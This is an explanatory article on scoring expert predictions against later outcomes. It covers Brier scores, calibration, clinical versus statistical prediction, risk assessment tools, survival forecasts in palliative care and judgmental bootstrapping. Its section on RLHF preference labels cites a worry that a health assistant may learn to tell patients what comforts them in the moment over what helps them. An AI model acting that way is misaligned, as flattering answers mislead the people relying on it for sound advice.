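# Scoring expert judgments against outcomes that resolve later

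## What it means to score a judgment against a later outcome

In outcome scoring, a professional commits to a judgment before the outcome is known, and a researcher later measures how close the judgment came to what happened. Researchers have tested doctors, psychologists, judges, political experts and scientific reviewers in this way. Weather forecasters were among the first, since their forecasts can be checked within days. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed the score now named after him and noted that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than fifty years.

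### The four parts of an outcome study

Every study of this kind has a judgment recorded before anyone knows the outcome, an outcome defined in advance, a comparator, and a score.

The judgment has to be recorded before the outcome is known because people misremember their own predictions. A doctor who hears that a patient has died will struggle to remember having given her a good chance of survival. The record can be a yes or no, a ranking of cases, or a probability. A probability is the most informative because it also records how unsure the expert is.

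The outcome is the later fact against which the researcher scores the judgment, such as a death, a new offence or an election result. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known. The outcome must be defined so that different people would identify it in the same way. "Reoffended" could mean an arrest, a conviction or a missed appointment with a parole officer, and each gives a different count. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes an astronomy pilot that did not meet this requirement. Raters labelled whether research questions had since been answered, and the two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pilot therefore had no settled outcome to score against. The paper's remedy is to use fewer labels, phrase the criteria as checkable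 conditions, and measure human agreement before scoring any judge. Even a well-defined outcome can be noisy, and sometimes the judgment itself changes it, as when a diagnosis leads to treatment that prevents the predicted death.

The percentage of forecasts that were correct can mislead without a comparator. In 1884, Sergeant John Finley began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States, and he reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. The full table, reproduced in the online guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, covers 2,803 forecasts, of which 2,708 (96.6%) were correct. Finley's forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28 of the 100 times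 he forecast one, but only 23 of the other 2,703 times (less than 1%). His percentage correct did not reflect this because tornadoes were so rare.

What a good result means depends on what the expert is compared with. Beating chance shows only that the expert has some information. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is a harder standard, and Finley failed to meet it. A simple rule is a fixed procedure that predicts from recorded facts without human judgment in the individual case, such as a formula that adds up a prisoner's past convictions. An expert who beats a rule has either used something the rule leaves out or combined the same facts better. Comparing experts with novices tests whether training and experience improve the judgment at all.

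### Agreement is a different test

Expert labels are usually checked against other experts' labels, and most are never compared with an outcome. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, describes a workflow for expert labeling in fields such as medicine and law, in which each step is meant to raise agreement between annotators. When two annotators deadlock, a neutral third expert steps in. The resulting labels are the standard for judging automated graders.

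Agreement among experts is worth measuring because low agreement limits how accurate a panel can be. If two experts contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Low agreement can also expose a weak standard. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set two minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) in advance, 0.80 and 0.667, as the condition for calling an automated judge adequate. Its experts reached 0.53 on whether an answer stated a given claim and 0.49 on a three-way label. The two automated judges agreed with the experts slightly better than the experts agreed with one another (kappas of 0.59 and 0.55 against 0.48). The paper rightly doesn't treat this as evidence that the judges are better than the experts, since the comparison is with a noisy panel.

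Low agreement among experts shows that some of them are wrong, but high agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose three radiologists read the same ten scans. All three learned in training that a ragged edge means cancer, and all three call the same eight scans malignant. Their kappa is 1, the maximum. Biopsies then find cancer in four of those eight scans and in both of the scans the panel cleared. The panel was right on four scans out of ten, while coin flips would have been right on five on average.

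A Pennsylvania parole study described in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) comes close to this in practice. It covered 743 parole decisions that followed interviews held in 1977 and 1978. An interviewer met each prisoner, rated the prognosis and the risk of future crime, and made a recommendation to the parole board, which followed it in all but one case. After a year, about a quarter of the released prisoners had "failed", which the board defined as anything from a technical parole violation to a new crime. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes; the largest correlation was .06. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rule violations had a correlation of .22.

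The board had seen the interviewer's recommendation, so the near-perfect match was partly deference and cannot count as two independent opinions. The .22 is also a weak result, as Dawes and his co-authors say, partly because the record captures only a small minority of crimes. Still, anyone who audited the process by comparing the interviewer with the board would have found almost nothing to correct.

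The same problem can arise with language models. In the astronomy pilot, every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a human. That pattern could come from shared training as easily as from shared insight, and agreement figures alone can't show which.

### Four ways to score

The hit rate is the share of judgments that proved correct. It is easy to understand, and it misleads when one outcome is much commoner than the other, as Finley's case shows. (Meteorologists often use "hit rate" for something else, the share of actual events that the forecaster caught. By that measure Finley scored 28 out of 51, or 55%.)

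Correlation with the outcome runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely judgments and outcomes rise and fall together. It ignores any constant error, so a forecaster who predicts every day's temperature exactly ten degrees too high has a correlation of 1.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome ranked above a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the cases, so a doctor who doubles every risk estimate keeps the same AUC, even if the new estimates are far too high.

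The Brier score is used for judgments stated as probabilities. For each case, the researcher takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the squares over all cases. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Brier's original version summed the squared gaps over both categories, such as rain and no rain, so his scores ran from 0 to 2. The usual version today runs from 0 to 1.

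Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or to play the system. Squaring the error achieves this. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but announces q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her choice of q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p, so she does best to announce what she believes.

For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.8 to five cases, four of which happen, and 0.3 to another five, one of which happens. In the first group, the squared error is 0.04 for each of the four events and 0.64 for the non-event, totaling 0.80. In the second group, it is 0.49 for the event and 0.09 for each of the four non-events, totaling 0.85. The sum over all ten cases is 1.65, so the Brier score is 0.165. A forecaster who always said 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

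The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that a Brier score splits into three terms. Group the cases by stated probability, and let group k hold n_k of the N cases, with stated probability f_k and observed frequency o_k. Let ō be the base rate over all the cases. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

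- The first term is calibration error. Calibration asks whether things said to be 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In the example the 0.8 group is exact, while the 0.3 group happened at a rate of 0.2, so the term is half of 0.1², or 0.005.
- The second term is discrimination, which is how well the judgments separate cases that have the outcome from cases that do not. The groups came out at 0.8 and 0.2 around a base rate of 0.5, so the term is 0.3², or 0.09. It lowers the score, which is to the forecaster's credit. Murphy's own word for it was "resolution", which would collide here with the resolving of a question.
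- The third term is base-rate uncertainty, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It belongs to the cases, and no forecaster can change it.

Together they give 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165. The table sets this forecaster beside three others who face the same ten cases.

| Says, for the two groups | Hit rate | Correlation | AUC | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.165 |
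| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 0 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% (coin toss) | undefined | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first three forecasters sort the cases equally well and have the same hit rate, correlation and AUC. Only the Brier score penalizes the overconfidence of the one who always forecasts with certainty. Brier wrote that such a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself". He also tabulated 85 rain forecasts by his own colleagues, and rain fell on only about half of the occasions when they had forecast a chance of 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when they forecast a higher chance, so the fault lay in calibration, which is easier to correct than poor sorting. A forecaster who learns that the event happens only half the time when she says 0.8 can forecast 0.5 in those cases instead.

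The fourth forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless, because their forecasts don't discriminate between events that happen and events that don't. Anyone who knows the base rate can achieve this calibration by giving that rate as every forecast.

Brier scores from different sets of cases are not directly comparable. Someone who assigned the tornado base rate of 1.8% to every one of Finley's forecasts would score about 0.018, far better than the 0.165 in the worked example, without any skill. Forecasters therefore often report a skill score, the proportional improvement over a reference forecast. In the worked example, with the base rate as the reference, the skill score is 1 − 0.165/0.25, or 0.34. A good score also does not guarantee a useful judgment. The meteorologists' guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but of little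 value.

### Preference labels

A preference label records which of two answers to the same request a rater judged better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, collect these labels in large numbers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. The reward model usually gives each answer a number, and a wider gap between two numbers means a higher predicted chance that a rater picks the answer with the larger one. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high numbers.

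This procedure has much of what an outcome study needs. The labels are on record, a comparator is easy to find, and a developer can compute a hit rate or a Brier score for the reward model on labels it has not seen. But the model is predicting another rater's choice. The procedure does not include following up with the person who asked about a chest pain or a lease to find out whether the preferred answer served them better than the rejected one would have. An excellent score on new labels shows that the reward model agrees with raters, which is the same test the parole interviewers passed.

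Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a related doubt about whether the labels record stable preferences. In one widely used dataset, a single rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, dropping the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The data cannot confirm that the filtered verdicts are better, and the paper leaves open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable in consistency checks even if the developer meant something else. They worry that a health assistant may learn to say what comforts patients in the moment at the expense of what helps them over time.

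For some requests, such as a limerick, the outcome is whether the user likes the answer, and a label from that user records it directly. But a rater who prefers one of two answers about a pension is in effect predicting that it will leave the person better off, much as a parole interviewer predicts that a prisoner will stay out of trouble. Psychologists, doctors and forecasters have been scored on predictions like these for decades. Their record bears on when professional judgment beats a simple rule, and on whether researchers can test preference labels in the same way, by recording the choice, waiting for the consequences and comparing the two.

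## Professionals and simple rules compared on the same cases

A college that wants to predict its applicants' grades can ask a counselor to read each file, or it can put test scores and school records into a formula. A researcher can collect both sets of predictions for the same applicants, wait a year, and score them against the grades the students earned. In studies like this, the professional and the rule use the same or nearly the same facts to predict the same outcome for the same cases, and their predictions are scored the same way. A difference in their scores therefore mostly reflects how well each turned the facts into a prediction. Researchers in this field call the professional "the clinician" whatever the job, so the term covers parole board members and admissions committees as well as doctors and psychologists.

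### Meehl's review

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the comparison its classic form in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. For Meehl, the comparison mattered in practice because a parole board or dental school has to make one prediction from each file, while a scientist looking for ideas can learn from both case histories and statistics. He argued that the prediction can come only from an explicit procedure or from informal judgment, and if the two disagree, the board or school can act on only one.

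Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both clinicians and a rule. The rule did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later reclassified that study as a tie because of an error in its statistics.

In the oldest study, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess published the parole outcomes of 3,000 offenders from three Illinois prisons. His rule counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and previous offences, pointed to success or failure on parole. Three prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts were slightly better than the rule at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided. Grove and Meehl treat the study as favoring the rule, though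 the margin depends on how heavily one penalizes the psychiatrists for the undecided cases.

In 1943, Sarbin compared college counselors' predictions of students' grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude test score and high school grades. The counselors had both of those, plus further test scores, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. The two methods were about equally accurate for women, but for men the formula explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

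Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia found a much larger gap. A thirty-item scale placed about 81% of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome categories, and the psychiatric staff placed about 45%. Hospital staff judged the outcomes and may have remembered the earlier prognoses, which would have favored the psychiatrists. But many of the scale's items were themselves psychiatric impressions, including whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". Wittman's rule therefore replaced the psychiatrists only in the last step, combining the impressions into a forecast.

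### The count across 136 studies

Meehl's book prompted decades of further comparisons, which *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled statistically in a meta-analysis. It included studies published in English since the 1920s that concerned health or human behavior and scored at least one prediction made by judgment and one made by rule. The topics ranged from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcies. The meta-analysis excluded non-human outcomes such as weather and stock prices, so its results provide little evidence about experts who forecast those.

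Grove's team included only studies in which the clinician and the rule made predictions about the same people and the rule used no facts that the clinician lacked. In most of these studies the clinician had extra facts, so unequal information can't easily explain a win for the rule. The team also dropped studies in which clinicians could pass on hard cases while the rule had to make a prediction. They dropped studies that reported only that the two methods did not differ significantly, without accuracy figures, which probably removed some ties.

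The 136 remaining studies contained 617 comparisons, because many researchers tested several rules or several groups of judges. One study of a personality test compared novices and experts with a very large number of formulas and supplied a disproportionate share of the total. In an early summary of the project, Grove and Meehl explain that they reduced each study to a single number by converting every accuracy figure to a common scale, taking the difference between rule and clinician for each possible pair, and keeping the median. They called a study a tie if that median was smaller than 0.1, which is the gap between hit rates of 60% and 50%, or between correlations of .57 and .50.

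In the 2000 report, 63 studies clearly favored the rule, 65 found the two about equal and 8 clearly favored the clinician. The early summary counted 64, 64 and 8 studies in those categories. The totals varied more in other analyses of the same studies, where the rule clearly won in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate.

Ties were about as common as wins for the rule. Grove and Meehl think it fair to credit ties to the rule because it is generally cheaper. That is reasonable when the facts are already on file, but less clearly so for something like Wittman's scale, which nobody can fill in until a psychiatrist has examined the patient.

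The researchers had hoped to find areas in which clinicians excel, but the eight studies that favored clinicians shared no obvious feature. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to sampling error and the clinicians' extra information. Clinicians' experience and professional training made little difference to how they did against the rule. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the facts included a clinical interview. Similarly, the ratings of parole interviewers in Pennsylvania predicted nothing.

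Later reviews of particular fields found gaps of different sizes. In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners spanning 56 years. In the most stringent subset of studies, rules were 13% more accurate than clinicians. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, the type of formula and the amount of information clinicians had, and it was smaller when clinicians knew the base rate. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for rules "not overwhelming" and asked both sides of the debate to be more moderate.

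In medical diagnosis, rules may have no general advantage over clinicians. *Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules versus Clinical Judgment* (2015) covers the small number of studies that tested a rule and clinicians on the same patients. The rules were rarely superior. Whichever method ruled out disease in more patients tended to miss more cases of it, which suggests that doctors and rules mostly used different thresholds for diagnosing disease. Comparing their hit rates would favor one method even if both had ranked the patients equally well.

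### Rules scored on the cases that shaped them

If a researcher finds the weights that best fit the grades of 35 students and then scores the formula on the same students, the formula will look more accurate than it is. Part of its fit comes from chance patterns in that group, and it will do worse on the next class. The clinicians' predictions were not fitted to the grades in this way, so the comparison is unfair to them.

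Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 17 hiring and university admissions studies with 25 separate samples. They left out rules whose developers had picked the predictors after seeing which ones worked, and they shrank the remaining correlations to estimate how the formulas would perform beyond the original sample. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

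| Outcome | Rule | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic success (faculty evaluations, examinations, finishing the degree) | .47 | .46 |

The rule's predictions account for about 19% of the variation in job performance between workers, and the experts' for about 8%. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that if a firm that hires 30% of its applicants used the experts' predictions instead of the rule's, it would lose a quarter of the gain in acceptable hires that its selection process could bring.

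These figures are for an organization that keeps refining its formula as results come in. Under a stricter correction, for a formula fitted once and then applied to new people, the formula's lead vanished for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not overtake the formula.

In eight of the 25 samples, the rule gave every predictor equal weight, so there were no weights to fit to chance. The rule's correlation with the outcome was still higher than the experts' in all eight, by .07 to .17. Overfitting can inflate the rule's advantage in the other samples, but it can't explain all of it. The experts did better in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students whose later academic success correlated .74 with faculty ratings and .54 with the rule.

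In most of these studies, the experts knew the jobs and organizations, had extensive information about the applicants, and in many cases had more information than the rule used. Critics' further objection, that studies of this kind set artificial tasks in which strangers judge paper files, therefore mostly does not apply. The outcome measure is a weaker point. "Job performance" here usually means a supervisor's rating, so both methods are partly predicting another person's opinion.

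### Judgments that were not judgments

Courts use predictions of violence to decide on detention, sentencing and release, so these predictions matter more than predictions of grades, but for a long time the evidence on them was worse. In one Texas capital case, a psychiatrist who had not met the defendant for 18 years judged him a high risk for future crime on clinical judgment alone, and the death sentence stood. By 2010, researchers had built more than 400 risk assessment tools to replace this sort of testimony. Each gives the assessor a list of risk factors and instructions for rating them. Some tools add up the ratings by a fixed formula, and others leave the overall judgment to the assessor.

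The case for the tools rested on the belief that they predict better than unaided judgment. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) re-examined the evidence for that belief in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*. They had no obvious motive to attack it, since Viljoen is an author of a risk tool for adolescents. They found nine earlier reviews, all with broader aims than this comparison, and coded the 46 primary studies of unaided judgment that those reviews drew on. They rated 41 of the 46 (89%) as having a high risk of bias.

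Only 15 of the 46 studies recorded what a professional thought the risk was. In 19, the researchers inferred the professional's judgment from a legal decision, for instance by assuming that anyone recommended for release had been judged low-risk. Others used a general prognosis or the completion of treatment instead. A legal requirement or a full prison can lead a board to release a prisoner it considers dangerous. If the prisoner reoffends, scoring the release as a failed prediction makes the board look worse at predicting than it is. The influential claim from the early 1980s that clinicians' predictions of violence were right at most one time in three came from five studies in this early literature.

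The comparisons were weak as well. Twenty-five studies looked only at unaided judgment, so reviewers had to compare them with tools tested on other people in other places. Only 12 tested a tool and a judgment on the same sample, and those generally compared the two figures without a significance test. Nine more used statistical models built for research, and almost none of these models had been tested on a second sample. Researchers, not working professionals, had done all the structured ratings. Viljoen and colleagues concluded that the reviews gave some indication in favor of the tools, and that the field needed a new review limited to direct comparisons.

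*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered review that included only studies directly comparing a tool with unaided judgments of risk. It covers 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than the judgments did.

This resolves the complaint that earlier reviewers had compared different samples. It also largely resolves the complaint about untested models, since the instruments compared were built for use in practice. The proxy problem should be smaller too, because the inclusion rule requires judgments of risk, though much depends on how each study recorded them. On the complaint about poor methods, the tools still outperformed professionals after the team accounted for risk of bias. This adjustment can show that better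 and worse studies point the same way, but it can't make up for a lack of good studies. The result also held across populations, assessment settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

Artificial tasks can also favor the human forecasters. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, members of the public recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But they learned whether they were right after each of their 50 predictions, which practicing clinicians seldom do. In a 2020 study, Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback, and the tools did significantly better than people.

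### Predicting death in palliative care

Death is a much clearer outcome than reoffending because the record is nearly complete and nobody disputes what counts. The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2) recruited 1,833 patients with incurable cancer at 27 sites in England and Wales between 2016 and 2018. A doctor and a nurse separately predicted whether each patient would live for days (under two weeks), weeks (two to seven weeks) or months (two months or more). If they disagreed, they discussed the case until they agreed on a prediction. The researchers later took the dates of death from health service records.

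Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) report in *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* that the shared predictions were right for 1,134 of 1,831 patients, or 61.9%. They compare this with the 33% expected from random choice among three categories. The clinicians also did much better than the rule of always predicting "months", which would have been right for 45%. They overestimated survival more often than they underestimated it, with 503 patients dying sooner than predicted and 194 living longer. They predicted "days" for only 188 patients, of whom 154 died within two weeks, but 251 other patients also died within that time.

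The form of the question greatly affected the score. Doctors were right 32% of the time when asked to pick, from ten options, the exact period in which a patient would die. They predicted that 99 patients would die in the third week, and 11 of them did. Stone and colleagues call this an artificial task, since a doctor at the bedside is more likely to say that a patient will probably die within three weeks. Doctors in effect made that prediction for 335 patients, and 226 of them (67%) died within three weeks.

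The doctors and nurses also gave a probability that the patient would be alive after 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days. Their average predictions were very close to the actual survival rates. For example, doctors gave a mean chance of 58% for surviving 30 days, and 60% of patients did. Agreement between averages is a weak test of calibration, because predictions that are too high and too low can cancel out, so the Brier scores are more informative. The table adds a skill score, which uses the study's overall survival rate as the reference forecast.

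| Days ahead | Patients alive | Doctors' Brier score | Doctors' skill | Nurses' Brier score | Nurses' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.017 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 0.036 | 0.35 | 0.040 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0.070 | 0.41 | 0.071 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 75.0% | 0.129 | 0.31 | 0.143 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 60.3% | 0.169 | 0.29 | 0.192 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 43.2% | 0.183 | 0.25 | 0.201 | 0.18 |

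The Brier scores get steadily worse as the horizon lengthens, and Stone and colleagues interpret this as accuracy improving close to death. The base rate explains part of the pattern, since almost everyone survives one day. Doctors did best at seven days by the skill score.

The published paper gives far higher skill figures, 0.984 for doctors at one day and 0.578 at 60 days. Those figures match a comparison with a forecast that every patient will certainly die, although the paper defines skill relative to the overall survival rate. The clinicians still show skill on the corrected figures, but much less.

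PiPS2 mainly tested the PiPS prognostic models, a set of rules for predicting survival, and used clinicians' predictions as the benchmark. Stone and colleagues conclude that clinicians' predictions should remain the benchmark for any new method. They probably would not have recommended this if one of the rules had clearly beaten the clinicians on these patients, so survival in palliative care looks more like the 65 studies in Grove's count where rules and professionals tied than the 63 where the rules did better.

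Survival is harder to predict for patients who are further from death. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, asked eight South Korean oncologists how many weeks each of 200 outpatients had left. The estimates were within a third of the actual survival time in 33.5% of cases, and the oncologists' confidence in an estimate was not significantly related to its accuracy. They were right 83% of the time about whether a patient would live 12 weeks, barely better than the 81.5% they would have scored by predicting survival for all 200. But their AUC of 0.79 shows that they had some ability to tell the sicker patients from the rest, which the hit rate doesn't reflect, as with Finley's tornado forecasts.

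Unlike the PiPS2 clinicians, they were more often too pessimistic than too optimistic. This is partly because the researchers enrolled only patients whose oncologists expected them to die within a year, and 64 of the 200 lived longer than that.

### Facts outside the file

The design is good at isolating the skill of combining a given set of facts. People are mediocre at this skill, partly because they weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next. To isolate it, a researcher has to decide in advance which facts count, which leaves out anything else the professional knew or could have found out.

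In PiPS2, two-thirds of the doctors' predictions were for patients they had known for less than a week, and 13% were for patients they had never met. Family doctors who had known their patients for years might have done better, but they might also have done worse, since Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors without a long relationship with the patient seemed to predict more accurately. PiPS2 included too few patients whom the doctor knew well to settle the question.

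Many studies in Grove's count gave clinicians more facts than the rule, but this seldom put the clinicians ahead. Those were facts that a researcher had thought to collect for every case, such as an interview or a personality score. A professional's best information is often a rare fact that no form asks for, like the newly broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home in Meehl's well-known example. Outside a study, a clinician who is unsure can also order another test, telephone the family or put off the decision. In a comparison on fixed files she has to answer immediately, and Grove's count left out studies that let clinicians decline to answer.

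## Why a formula built from an expert's judgments can beat the expert

Most of the rules in those comparisons took their weights from past outcomes, which many professionals never see. A psychologist at a suicide prevention center rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but she only occasionally finds out what a caller went on to do. The center could use a method that Goldberg (1970) suggested in *Man Versus Model of Man*. It would build a formula that predicts her ratings from the facts she records, such as the number of past attempts and whether the caller has a weapon, and then use the formula's ratings instead of hers. This method, called judgmental bootstrapping, needs no outcomes, and it rests on the surprising claim that the formula will usually be more accurate than the psychologist.

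### The lens model

The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s, explains how this can happen. The judge cannot observe the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, which are recorded facts that go along with the outcome imperfectly. A researcher fits two regressions to the same cues. One finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the outcome, and the other finds the weighted sum that best predicts the judge's judgments. The correlation r between judgments and outcomes is then

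$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- R_e is how predictable the outcome is: the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- R_s is how consistent the judge is: the correlation between her judgments and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
- G is how well her weights match the world's: the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- C is what she knows beyond the weighted cues: the correlation between the part of the outcome that the first sum misses and the part of her judgments that the second sum misses.

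The equation has two terms because each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a remainder, and the remainders are uncorrelated with the cues. Judgment and outcome can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts (the first term) or their remainders (the second). A formula that copies the judge keeps the predicted part of her judgments and drops the remainder, so its correlation with the outcome is G × R_e.

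Suppose R_e is 0.6, R_s is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0. The judge's correlation with the outcome is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432, while her formula's is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If C is 0.3 instead, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144, which raises the judge's correlation to 0.576 and leaves the formula's at 0.54. They tie when C is 0.225. In general, the judge beats her formula only if the second term is larger than G × R_e × (1 − R_s), the correlation she loses through inconsistency.

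R_s and C both cover more than their short names suggest. A judge who applies a complicated rule with perfect consistency will still have an R_s below 1, because a weighted sum can't fully reproduce her judgments. If her rule is good, its benefit appears in C, along with the benefit of any facts the researcher did not record.

### Copying 29 clinicians

Goldberg tested the idea on 861 psychiatric patients whose diagnosis, either psychosis or neurosis, was known. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated the patients from least to most psychotic, using eleven scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Meehl, who collected the data, chose this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores. A weighted sum would miss such a pattern, so the task should have favored the clinicians.

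The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas that copied them had .31. Of the 29 clinicians, 25 did worse than their own formulas, and none of the other four was ahead by more than .01. The formulas still beat 72% of the clinicians when Goldberg built each one from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, so overfitting doesn't explain the advantage.

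The average values were .46 for R_e, .77 for R_s, .68 for G and .08 for C. The clinicians saw only the scores, so their small positive C must come from reading patterns in them. At six of the seven hospitals and clinics that supplied patients, this skill was too small to put the clinicians clearly ahead of the formulas built from their judgments. At the seventh, C was .19 and the clinicians' weights were a poor match for those that best predict the outcome (G was .24). The clinicians there reached .20, and the formulas only .13.

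A formula that copied a clinician's judgments helped less than two other methods. One was a simple rule from Goldberg's earlier research, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others. Its correlation was .44, higher than the best clinician's .39. The other was averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings, which reached .35, compared with .33 for a formula that copied the average. Averaging raised R_s from .77 to .89 because the clinicians' individual errors partly canceled out. It also kept the clinicians' shared ways of reading patterns in the scores, which a formula that copies them discards. But it requires all 29 clinicians to read every file.

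### Equal and random weights

A formula built from an expert's judgments could beat the expert because her weights are good but she applies them inconsistently, or because almost any weights do well if applied consistently. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a test that he and Corrigan devised to separate these explanations. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favor, and drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times for each of five tasks. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

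| Task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (the 861 patients) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
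| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

Random weights did about as well as the copies or better, except in the artificial task with the ellipses. Equal weights did better still. The copies therefore beat the judges mostly because they were consistent, and the judges' own weights added little beyond the right directions.

The fourth row is the study of graduate admissions that Dawes first published in 1971. Faculty members at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. The admissions committee's earlier ratings correlated .19 with these faculty ratings. The equal-weight formula, which used only an entrance test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, reached .48. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committee's figure comes from only 23 students, and a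 correlation from so few people can easily be off by .2. The number is small because the committee's rating scale changed from year to year. The comparison also leaves out any applicants the committee rated low and turned away, which tends to lower the committee's correlation.

Equal weights do well because changing the weights usually changes the ranking of cases only slightly. If two cues are uncorrelated, a formula that counts the first twice and one that counts the second twice still correlate at .80. Adding cues also cancels some of the error in each. If three standardized cues each correlate at .3 with the outcome and .2 with one another, their sum correlates at .44 with the outcome. Fitted weights can beat equal weights on new cases, but Dawes estimates that this takes 15 to 20 cases per cue.

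Somebody still has to choose the cues, measure them and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and Dawes thinks experts are good at this. He cites a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

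Dawes knew of one published study in which formulas built from experts' judgments did not beat the experts. In 1976, Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict, from five financial ratios, which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right for 74% of the firms and their formulas for 72%. Goldberg reanalyzed the data after rescaling the ratios, which had very skewed distributions, and 72% of the formulas then beat the officers they were built from. So the result can depend on how the researcher prepares the inputs. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the right prediction for 80% of the firms.

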